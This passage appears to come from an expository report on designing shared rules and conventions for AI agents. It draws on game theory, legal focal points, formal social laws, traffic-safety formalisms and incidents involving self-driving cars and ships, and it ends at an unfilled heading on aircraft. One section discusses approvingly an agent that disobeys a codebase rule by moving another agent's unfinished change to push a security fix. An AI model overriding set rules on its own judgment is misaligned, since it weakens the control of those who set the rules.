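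Private signals can give players better results than public ones. In another of Aumann's examples, two players each get 6 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither yields, both get 0. A device chooses with equal probability between telling both to yield, telling only the first to yield and telling only the second to yield. Each player sees only their own instruction. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so yielding averages 4 and going averages 3.5. A player told to go knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by going but 6 by yielding. So both obey, and each averages 5. Tossing a coin in public to decide who goes would give them an average of 4.5. The scheme depends on secrecy, because a player who learned that both had been told to yield would go instead. A scheduler for AI agents might likewise achieve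 more by telling each agent only its own slot.

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that in experiments with a mediator, the vast majority of subjects follow its recommendations, though it is hard to tell why. But a signal cannot solve a social dilemma by itself. On the lake, a boat told to "fish lightly" would still do better to ignore the instruction.

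The crossing also shows a problem with Lewis's definition. A driver who waits gets 0 whether or not the other car goes, so he has no reason to prefer that it goes. Robert Sugden gives a stronger example, the rule that whoever already holds a disputed thing may keep it. The loser follows this rule to avoid a fight but would much rather the holder gave way. Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop Lewis's fourth condition. Their definition is probably the better one for rulebooks, since most rules about who goes first have a loser each time they apply.

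### Tipping from one convention to another

In *The Economics of Convention* (1996), the economist H. Peyton Young gives the example of Australian railways. New South Wales and Victoria used different gauges, so every rail journey between Sydney and Melbourne involved a change of trains at the border. A mismatch like this can last a long time even when everyone would prefer a single standard.

Suppose agents that hand work to one another can label it by scheme A or scheme B. Two agents gain 2 each if both use A, 1 each if both use B, and nothing if they use different schemes. If a fraction *p* of the others use A, an agent gains 2*p* on average by using A and 1 − *p* by using B. It therefore does better by switching to A only when *p* is more than a third. When *p* is lower, an agent that tries A does worse and goes back to B. Once *p* passes a third, each agent that switches gives the rest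 more reason to switch.

Young argues that this produces long periods of no change and then sudden shifts. Foot binding lasted for many centuries in China and almost disappeared within a generation. In the United States, a change in the law in the early 1960s made expected benefits about equal for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but retirements continued to cluster at 65 until well into the 1990s.

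In Young's models, people see a sample of what others have done recently and usually choose the best reply to it. Now and then they do something else, by mistake or as an experiment, and enough of these deviations at once can push a group over its threshold. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, likewise found that continuing random changes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that survive in the long run.

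Suppose thirteen agents all deal with each other, and each slips into the other labelling scheme one time in a hundred. If they all use B, five must slip to A at once before the rest gain by following, because five out of twelve partners is more than a third, whereas nine must slip to B if they all use A. The chance that five particular agents slip together is one in ten billion, and for nine it is one in a billion billion. In the long run, the group will therefore use A nearly all the time.

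"Long enough" may be far too long to help the agents. Change is much quicker where each agent deals with only a few neighbours. An agent with four neighbours has reason to switch to A once two of them do, so the change can start in a small group and spread.

### Stable conventions that nobody should want

The better scheme is not always the more stable one, though it is in the labelling example. Suppose agents can pool their jobs on one large machine or run them separately. Pooling is worth 3 to an agent if its partner also pools and nothing otherwise, while running separately is always worth 2. Everyone would be better off if everyone pooled. But pooling is the better choice for an agent only when more than two thirds of the others do it, so it takes fewer slips to break up a group that pools than to start one.

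Game theorists describe running separately as risk-dominant. In a game like this one, that means it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to pool or run separately. Young points out that in such models a population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, which may not be the best one. A public rule could help by persuading everyone to start pooling on the same day.

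Unfair conventions can be just as stable as fair ones. Suppose the traffic light shows green to one road nine times out of ten. Drivers on that road average a payoff of 0.9 and drivers on the other average 0.1, yet a driver facing a red light still does better by waiting.

Being well informed can also decide who gets the larger share. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. Buyer and seller each made a demand, and both got what they asked for if the total was 17 or less, and nothing otherwise. Buyers learned about the seller's earlier demands through their contacts among the other buyers. In 11 of 13 trials, nearly all the buyers settled on the same demand. Buyers demanded about 10% more on average when each had four contacts than when five of the six had only one. According to Young, a buyer who sees only a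 couple of past demands can easily mistake an unusually high one for the going rate, and then asks for less. If agents learn their terms from experience, owners whose agents see little of the market could end up with worse terms for the same reason.

### Law as a focal point

Schelling imagined a busy crossing where the traffic light has failed and a bystander steps into the road to direct the cars. The bystander has no authority and can't fine anyone, but a driver who sees the bystander wave the other car on has good reason to stop. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law often works like this. In his account, law publicly picks out one outcome, which leads people to expect that outcome and act on the expectation, independently of any penalty or respect for the law.

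The economist Kaushik Basu argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that a law is only ink on paper, and that even the police officers and judges who enforce it act on what they expect others to do. A new law can therefore only steer a society towards an equilibrium that was already possible.

This is hard to test outside a laboratory, since real laws usually come with penalties and authority. McAdams and Nadler (2003) removed both in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*. They recruited 103 students, eight of whom served as "leaders" while the rest played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. In each round, both players chose to insist or to yield. If only one insisted, that player earned $2 and the other earned nothing. If both yielded, they earned $1 each, and if both insisted, they lost $1 each.

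In some sessions, before each round, a spinner or a leader publicly recommended which player should insist and which should yield. The instructions made clear that players could ignore the recommendation. With no message, players chose what would have been the recommended action 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The figure was 65% with the spinner, 74% with a leader picked by lot, and 76% with a leader who had done well in a quiz. The difference between the two kinds of leader could easily be due to chance.

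The spinner result is the most informative, because nobody could think a spinner had authority, and following it left one of the players with nothing. Players also came to see its recommendations as a standard of fairness. They rated opponents who followed a recommendation as fairer than those who ignored it, and thought it especially unfair to insist against the recommendation. This partly supports Lewis's view that conventions turn into norms.

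The students' instructions never mentioned law, so *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) tested two imaginary disputes that did. In the first, 361 people read that they and a stranger both claimed the same cat. In one version, if both insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might kill it, the worst result for both. In the other, it would instead go to a good home far away, and insisting was the better choice whatever the stranger did. Some participants also read that the stranger legally owned the cat, but that the police and courts would do nothing about it.

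In the second dispute, 92 law students negotiated a contract and had to propose a remedy for breach. Some learned that the law's default remedy, which applies when a contract doesn't name one, was the one the other side wanted. Again there were two versions, one in which any contract was better than none and one in which it was not. The table gives the share who insisted on the remedy they preferred.

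| Dispute | No relevant law | Law favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, both insisting is worst for both | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, insisting always pays | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, any deal beats none | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, no deal beats a bad one | 90% | 78% |

In both disputes, the law made more difference when the parties needed to coordinate, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is weaker than McAdams and Nadler suggest. The gap between the law's effects in the two versions was statistically significant in the contract dispute but not in the cat dispute. The contract study had only about 23 people in each group, and nobody in either study had a real cat or contract at stake.

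McAdams and Nadler also list the conditions under which law fails as a focal point. People may not have heard of the law, or may interpret it differently from one another. They may have nothing to coordinate. Or an existing habit may stand out more than the new rule, which would explain why Los Angeles pedestrians in 1925 seldom used their new right to stop a car by raising a hand.

Focal points matter even on the lake. If the crews meet year after year, the threat of retaliation may be enough to hold them to a limit. But they could limit the number of boats, the catch or the fishing days, and each crew may prefer a different method. Until they agree on one, nobody can say who has broken the limit. A written rule can settle which method to use, even if something else has to make the crews obey it.

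### Where AI agents may differ from drivers

Focal points work between people who find the same things obvious. AI models that learned from much the same human writing may well agree that noon at Grand Central is the natural choice. They are less likely to agree where their developers trained them differently, for example on whether an agent that meets an obstacle should press on or give way. Aumann's theory similarly assumes that the players begin with the same probabilities and differ later only because of what each has observed. But agents from two developers could see the same evidence and still disagree about what the other will do.

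Young's models apply only when players meet often and remember some of what happened. An agent that starts every task with an empty memory has no precedents to follow unless its developer or the shared environment supplies a record. Agents that do remember might meet thousands of times a day, so they could form or abandon a convention within hours.

The models also treat slips as rare and independent, whereas a single update can change every agent that a company runs. In the labelling example, a company with just over a third of the agents could move all the agents from B to A overnight. A company with more than two thirds could move them all back to B, even though B is worse for every agent.

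The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the agents read the situation the same way. Suppose one agent has given way to another twenty times on a shared codebase. Each time, the agent that gave way had started later, had the smaller change to make, and belonged to the smaller company. The rule could be based on any of these facts. The two agents may have learned different rules from the same twenty meetings, and they will find out only when a late starter arrives with a large change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden argues that people can't learn a convention from experience unless they already share some sense of which features of the past matter. A written rule can name the feature, for instance by giving priority to whichever agent started first. The agents would still have to agree on whether an agent starts when its owner makes the request or when it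 makes its first edit.

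## Can a rulebook be designed and checked before the agents meet?

A designer can sometimes prove, before any agent runs, that a set of rules will prevent collisions and still let every agent do its work. Computer scientists have done this for robots on a grid and for cars following one another. These proofs depend on a simplified model of the world, and most assume that every agent follows the rules.

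### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a plan to fill a building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, or would want to reprogram them whenever a robot joined or left. But if the robots negotiated each time their paths crossed, they might have to negotiate at every step. A social law avoids both problems. It is a set of restrictions, fixed in advance, that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey.

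In their model, a state describes an agent's situation, such as where a robot is. An action takes the agent from one state to another, though the result may depend on what other agents do. A constraint forbids an action in every state where a given condition holds, such as "Do not move left in an odd-numbered row." A social law is a set of these constraints, with at most one for each action.

The designer also chooses some "focal" states that agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful. Each added restriction makes the other agents more predictable but leaves every agent with fewer options.

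Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, where two robots collide if they are at the same point. Their first law, for robots that cannot sense one another, requires every robot to keep moving along a single loop that snakes through the whole grid. The robots never collide, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may have to travel almost 10,000 steps to reach the point just behind it.

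The second law is for robots that can see the points next to them. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and a robot travelling along a column wins any tie. If robots instead gave way to the right, as drivers do in many countries, four that reached a crossing together from four sides would each wait for the one on its right, and none would move. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block containing its destination. Inside the block it must follow a set route with compulsory waits, so that it never catches up with a robot that entered earlier.

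A trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps under this law, if the grid is large and has few robots for its size. A trip of 100 steps on the 100 × 100 grid would take roughly 300. Most of the law resembles ordinary traffic rules, except for the route inside the blocks, which the proof depends on.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these laws by hand. They also proved that computing a useful law from a description of the agents and their goals is an NP-complete problem. This means that a proposed law is fairly easy to check, but every known general method of finding one can become impractically slow as the number of states grows.

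Designing a rulebook is difficult because bans interact. One agent's plan may be reliable only if the rulebook forbids overtaking, while another plan requires overtaking. With many such choices, the designer must solve a large logic problem in which each ban is either on or off, and a change that fixes one plan may break several others.

When few actions are available in each state, one set of conditions makes the problem manageable: the number of focal states is fixed, there are short plans between them, and those plans pass through a predictable series of states. If any of these three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again.

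The other way to make the problem manageable is probably more useful in practice. It requires an agent's state to divide into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, with only a few laws affecting each component. A law about shutting windows has no effect on where a robot can drive, so the designer has far fewer combinations to consider. The designers of a rulebook for a shared codebase could likewise separate the rules about editing files from those about spending the computing budget. They would also need to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work, so a slow method might be acceptable.

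### How much disobedience a rule can survive

Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens when some agents disobey. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, gave designers a way to check this. They model a system as states joined by arrows, each representing an action by one agent. The rules forbid some of these arrows. A designer tests the rules by deleting the forbidden arrows and checking whether the rules' purpose is achieved. To test what happens when some agents disobey, the designer deletes only the obedient agents' forbidden arrows and checks again.

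In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and take turns to pick up or release equipment.

| Agent | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| A | Printer and PC |
| B | Printer and scanner |
| C | Scanner and PC |
| D | Scanner |

The rule is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. Its purpose is for every agent to get what it needs again and again. If A disobeys, it can keep the printer from B forever, and B can do the same to A, so both are "necessary". Together they are not "sufficient", because C and D could each keep a scanner, which would leave B without one. If A, B and either C or D obey, the rule achieves its purpose whatever the remaining agent does.

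The resilience of a set of rules is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whichever agents they are, without defeating the purpose. In this example it is zero, because A can defeat the purpose alone. If A leaves, the same rule still achieves its purpose if any one of the others disobeys. If all four agents needed only a PC, it would do so even if any two disobeyed. Resilience thus depends on how scarce the equipment is as well as on the rule.

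Resilience is also computationally hard to work out in general, since a designer may have to consider a huge number of possible groups of offenders. Checking whether one particular group's obedience is enough is much easier when the purpose is that something must always, or never, happen. The designer then needs to test only the case where that group obeys and no one else does, because further obedience can only help.

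For AI agents, the groups that matter most may be those that share a developer. A rule that works when any two of ten agents break it could still fail after one faulty update from a company that supplies four of the ten. A designer should therefore test what happens when each developer's agents fail together.

### Rules that agents would choose to keep

Resilience measures how many agents can break a rule before it stops working, but not whether they have a reason to break it. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) used simulation to look for sets of rules that agents would follow out of self-interest. They call a rule evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all agents follow it, no agent does better by following a different one.

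Their software watches simulated cars and notes each kind of encounter that needs coordination. It then creates several possible rules for that encounter, such as "give way to the right" and "never give way", assigns them to different cars and scores the results. The better rules spread according to the formula

new share = old share + old share × (rule's score − average score)

In a worked example, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Never giving way scores 0.25 and giving way to the right scores 0.6, so the average is 0.425. The share of cars giving way to the right rises from 50% to about 59% in one round.

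The main experiment simulated a junction of two roads on a 7 × 7 grid. A car scored 0 for crashing, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. In all 1,000 runs, the cars settled on a stable set of rules, after 54 rounds on average. Where one of two cars had to wait, they settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time, as expected if both conventions work equally well. The researchers then ran 100 more simulations in which every car began with one of these stable sets of rules, and added cars with random alternatives in each round. The original rules prevailed every time.

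Under these stable rules, the cars avoided at most 93% of collisions, because in about a tenth of cases where one car followed another, they settled on driving on instead of keeping a safe distance. Driving on can work because the car in front does not always stop. The results also depended heavily on the payoffs. When stopping was worth no more than crashing, the cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When stopping was worth as much as moving, they all gave way to each other and none of them moved.

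A designer could use this method to predict whether agents will accept a draft rulebook, if the payoffs in the simulation are realistic. But the method cannot produce a rule that helps the group when following it goes against each member's own interests, such as a limit on fishing in the lake. Morales and colleagues propose adding sanctions for such cases.

### When two rules conflict

A self-driving car sometimes cannot obey every rule at once, so its designers must decide which rule it should break. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at the company nuTonomy. In this method, a rule is a formula that scores how badly each possible outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if,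 for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double white line into an empty lane.

| Rule, highest priority first | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 1 | 0 |
| Do not cross a double line | 0 | 1 |

The car crosses the line, because doing so scores better on the higher-ranked rule. If the order were reversed, it would hit the obstacle.

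The order of the rules is harder to choose when both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues tested their planning software with two vehicles approaching slowly, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both too close to avoid. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and the impact would be gentler. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, even though the impact was harder. Censi and colleagues think that regulators, not engineers, should make such choices, after public debate.

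Designers can also leave the order of priority partly open. A regulator could rank the safety rules and let developers decide whether a smoother ride matters more than a shorter route. Censi and colleagues prove that developers can add rules at the bottom, or rank rules that had no order between them, without reversing any preference the original rulebook had settled. Many developers could therefore extend the same core rulebook, as long as they kept its existing rules and rankings.

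NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A single order of priority among the rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, allows priorities to change with the setting, because hesitation that would be harmless on a quiet road can confuse other drivers at a busy junction.

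### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Ranking "do not collide" first does not tell a car how much room to leave for braking. The law usually leaves this to a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for the car technology company Mobileye, turns that duty into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The model formalises five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

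For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* is the speed of the front car and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, the least it has promised, while the front car brakes at *B*, the hardest that the model allows for. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers as it stops.

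Take a car following a van, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Suppose that *ρ* is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 5 and *B* is 8. These values are only for illustration. Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

By comparison, the two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code advises would be 40 metres at this speed.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car must start braking at a rate of at least *b* within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. In heavier traffic, the car calculates a limit for each nearby vehicle and follows the strictest. If all road users followed the full model and its assumptions held, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down,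 Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because road tests alone would take too long. They estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

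The result still depends on the values in the formula. Setting the van's maximum braking at 6 reduces the minimum gap to 21 metres, which may be too short if the van brakes at 8. Assuming that the van could stop dead raises the gap to 54 metres and slows traffic. The car cannot determine how hard the van can brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

### A junction built for machines

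Traffic rules make many allowances for human limits, such as the pause between one green light and the next. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) argue that these allowances will waste time once most cars drive themselves. They imagine a self-driving car waiting at a red light in the middle of the night with nobody nearby.

They propose replacing the lights with a reservation system. As a car approaches, its driving software sends a request to a program that manages the junction, with details such as the car's arrival time, speed and size. The program checks whether the car can cross safely, then confirms the reservation, refuses it or offers an alternative. A car without a reservation must not enter. If a message is lost, the car is delayed but the junction remains safe.

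*Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program* (Dresner, 2008) describes the simplest policy, first come, first served. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles, and when two cars need the same tile at the same moment, the one that asked first gets it. Cars don't need to know which policy the manager uses, so the protocol for requests can stay the same when the rule for granting them changes. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes a later version that auctions the slots, which gives priority to drivers who value their time more highly. It also reports that in Dresner and Stone's simulations, reservations cut delays drastically compared with traffic lights when traffic was balanced and every car drove itself.

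AI agents could reserve a file in a shared codebase in much the same way. The codebase could also block edits from any agent that hasn't reserved the file, which would be regimentation. A road junction's system can reject a reservation but cannot physically stop a car from driving in.

### What a proof leaves out

Each of these proofs applies to a simplified world. The robots on the grid move in step and never break down, and the van never brakes harder than *B*. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a criticism by Pek and colleagues that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety's assumptions about other road users may be too simple for traffic that mixes people and machines. No proof can settle how self-driving cars behave on real roads.

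A rule can also depend on something agents cannot observe. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against littering in public places assumes that people can recognise litter and public places. Likewise, a proof that the computing cluster always finishes jobs with a deadline first would assume that every claimed deadline is genuine.

Two developers may also turn the same sentence into different code. Censi and colleagues give three ways to score violations of a 45 km/h speed limit, based on whether the car exceeds it, for how long, or for how long multiplied by how far its top speed exceeds the limit. If a car has to speed briefly to get out of danger, it might drive at 50 km/h for ten seconds or at 60 km/h for four. The two options tie under the first method, 60 km/h is better under the second, and 50 km/h is better under the third.

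| How the developer scores the violation | 50 km/h for 10 seconds | 60 km/h for 4 seconds | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any speeding counts as 1 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Seconds over the limit | 10 | 4 | 60 km/h |
| Seconds × km/h over the limit | 50 | 60 | 50 km/h |

All three developers could reasonably say they had implemented "keep below 45 km/h". But a car that expects another to drive at 50 km/h may pull out in front of it when it is driving at 60.

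### Formal rules or plain language

A published formula would prevent this disagreement, which is one of the best reasons to write rules formally. A computer can also search formal rules for conflicts and deadlocks before anyone uses them. After an accident, investigators can use the formula to calculate whether a car kept its distance, instead of arguing about what "too close" means.

Formal rules are rigid, however, and agents built on language models may not need everything spelled out. They can apply a general standard to a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a codebase's rules forbid agents to touch one another's unfinished changes, and one such change is blocking an urgent security fix. An agent that follows the formal rule leaves the security flaw open, but an agent told not to disrupt others' work "without good reason" can recognize that the fix is a good reason. Shalev-Shwartz and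 colleagues themselves present their formula as only one interpretation of the duty of care, whose meaning shifts with social expectations and court decisions.

An agent may be too ready to accept its own owner's reasons as good. Nobody can prove in advance how two different models will interpret "good reason", and either model's interpretation may change when its developer releases a new version. People use courts to settle what a standard means, but agents would need a much faster method.

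Formal rules therefore seem best when agents must predict each other exactly and the system can measure the relevant facts, such as which reservation came first or how far apart two cars are. General standards are better for rare cases that depend on the reasons for an action. A rulebook could contain both, much as the Highway Code combines legal duties with advice.

A formal rule will still sometimes forbid the right action. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should distinguish between kinds of disobedience. It would sanction some violations but also log them as a sign that the rule may need reform. It would sanction trolls too, but give them no influence over the rules. Under this system, the agent with the security fix could move the unfinished change, accept the sanction and leave a record of why the rule needs an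 exception.

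## What has happened where machines from different makers already share written rules?

Cars, ships, aircraft and web crawlers from rival makers already operate under shared written rules. The rules have worked best in aviation, where every airliner must carry approved equipment and a collision destroys both aircraft. They have worked worst on the web, where anyone can release a crawler and operators lose little by ignoring the rules.

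### Cars without drivers

American states write the rules of the road, and self-driving cars must follow the same signs, signals and right-of-way rules as everyone else. Federal regulators can press for a recall if a vehicle is unsafe. In California, a company also needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict or withdraw it.

Obeying the law to the letter also causes trouble. In 2015 the car-parts company Delphi sent a prototype self-driving car from San Francisco to New York that kept to every speed limit, even when it held up traffic. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* reports that other drivers made rude gestures at the engineers inside. In the same article, Alain Kornhauser, a transport researcher at Princeton, complains that American traffic laws come with a "wink". Everyone knows they can drive at 64 miles an hour where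 the limit is 55, he says, and he asks why the posted limit isn't 64.

A company can get into trouble for programming its cars to break traffic rules the way many people do. Tesla let cars with a test version of its driving software roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Federal regulators objected, and in February 2022 Tesla recalled the software in nearly 54,000 cars.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Drivers should treat a dead signal as an all-way stop. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had built that rule into its cars and said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. When a car was unsure, it also asked a remote worker to confirm what it should do. This was sensible for each car alone, but so many cars asked the same few workers at once that the workers fell behind, and cars blocked junctions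 until Waymo suspended the service.

A more basic failure involved school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that term when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. The district recorded more violations, and federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. Few traffic rules are more definite than this one, so better wording would not have helped. A ticket may make one careless driver more careful, but Waymo's cars shared their software, so the same mistake could recur anywhere in the fleet until engineers found the cause.

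Roadworks and police operations are even harder for driverless cars, because people on the spot change the rules. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), similar incidents had occurred in May, and the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

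The ban took effect on 11 November. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the rides resume. Until then, Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

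A study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so these incidents do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than people. The cars are good at avoiding collisions but less good at recognizing when a row of cones or a weaving patrol car has replaced the usual rule.

Police have also had to work out whom to cite. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and let it go, saying their citation books had no box for a robot. Since July 2026 a California law has let police issue the manufacturer with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict the company's permit, and losing access to freeways would cost a robotaxi business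 far more than a ticket. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly makes an authorised company responsible for how its car drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drove.

### A highway code for machines

An engineer at a self-driving car company told Tennant and colleagues that traffic law leaves too much for people to settle after a crash, and said, "Tell me in advance!" In 2019 researchers and a self-driving car company jointly called for a "digital highway code", a public, complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws, codes and conventions. It would specify when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, whether it may mount the pavement, and how it should pass a defective traffic light. It could also set exact minimum distances for following and overtaking, which police could then enforce. Ranked rulebooks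 and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, described earlier, are two ways of writing parts of such a code.

Tennant and colleagues are wary of a digital code. They describe behaviour on the road as layered, with the Highway Code's legal duties and advice lying between physical limits and drivers' habits. In their view, a digital code would flatten these layers by turning advice into requirements and applying one version in places with different habits. It would also never be complete. One machine-learning researcher complained to them that California's handbook for drivers doesn't mention people who cross the street on a skateboard.

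They worry most about who would decide the new rules. Discussion of the rules mostly uses the language of technical standards, which few road users understand, and everyone else on the street might then have to adapt to the machines, much as American pedestrians had to adapt to cars in the 1920s.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 weaken the case for a complete code. Waymo's engineers already knew what the law required at a stopped school bus and at a dead traffic light. On Route 101, a digital notice of which lanes the road crew had closed might have helped more than any statement of the law. Britain has begun this less ambitious task with the 2024 Act, which lets the government require local authorities to publish their traffic orders as digital data. These orders set such things as speed limits and closures.

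### Ships and good seamanship

Ships from every country follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which governments agreed in 1972 through what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. When two vessels meet, most of the steering rules give each a different job. If two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. It should act early, turn enough for the other to notice, and avoid crossing ahead. The other vessel must stand on, keeping its course and speed, so that the first can plan its turn around a predictable path. If two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard.

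The duty to stand on has limits, because the other vessel may never give way. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other is not keeping clear, and must do so once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. When it manoeuvres, it should, if possible, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side, because a late turn to starboard by the other would bring the two together again. Fifty-one people died in 1956 when the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket, under an earlier version of the rules, after one turned to port and the other to starboard.

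The regulations give no numbers for any of these duties, such as the distance at which a risk of collision begins or the moment at which a failure to give way becomes "apparent". Crews must rely on good seamanship instead. Following the rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, and a crew may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

Officers learn how to apply the rules through experience at sea, but a software developer has to choose a threshold, such as the distance at which a ship should act. If one developer's give-way ship begins to turn at two miles, and another's stand-on ship stops waiting for it to act at three, the stand-on ship will manoeuvre first. The give-way ship will then have to plan around a ship whose course or speed is changing.

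Judges can disagree about the text too. In 2015 the container ship *Ever Smart*, leaving the port of Jebel Ali near Dubai, hit the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting outside the channel for a pilot. Two English courts held that the crossing rules did not apply, because *Ever Smart* was in a narrow channel, which has a rule of its own. In 2021, when the regulations were almost half a century old, the Supreme Court held that the crossing rules did apply, which made *Alexandra 1* the give-way vessel. *Ever Smart*'s share of the blame then fell from 80% to 70%.

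Governments check compliance mainly through certificates for ships and officers and inspections in port. Large ships broadcast their positions and carry voyage recorders, so investigators can usually reconstruct a collision. A breach that causes no harm is much less likely to have consequences for those responsible. After a collision, courts divide the loss between the owners in proportion to fault, which gives each owner a reason to care about the rules beyond avoiding damage to its own ship.

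Autonomous ships are only beginning to enter this system. In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for them, which sets goals requiring autonomous and remotely operated ships to be as safe as conventional ones (IMO, 2026). The code has applied to large cargo ships on international voyages since 1 July 2026, but for at least two years governments may choose whether to use it. A ship can fall under the code even with a crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that the people responsible for the ship, whether aboard or ashore, should be able to understand its outputs and override it.

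The new code covers how companies build, certify and operate such ships. The 1972 regulations still determine which ship gives way and require a lookout "by sight and hearing", a phrase that is awkward to apply to cameras and microphones. Nobody yet knows how well autonomous ships from different makers will apply those regulations to one another. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that few ships sail without a crew or under remote control, though a growing number are on trial.

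### Aircraft that agree in seconds

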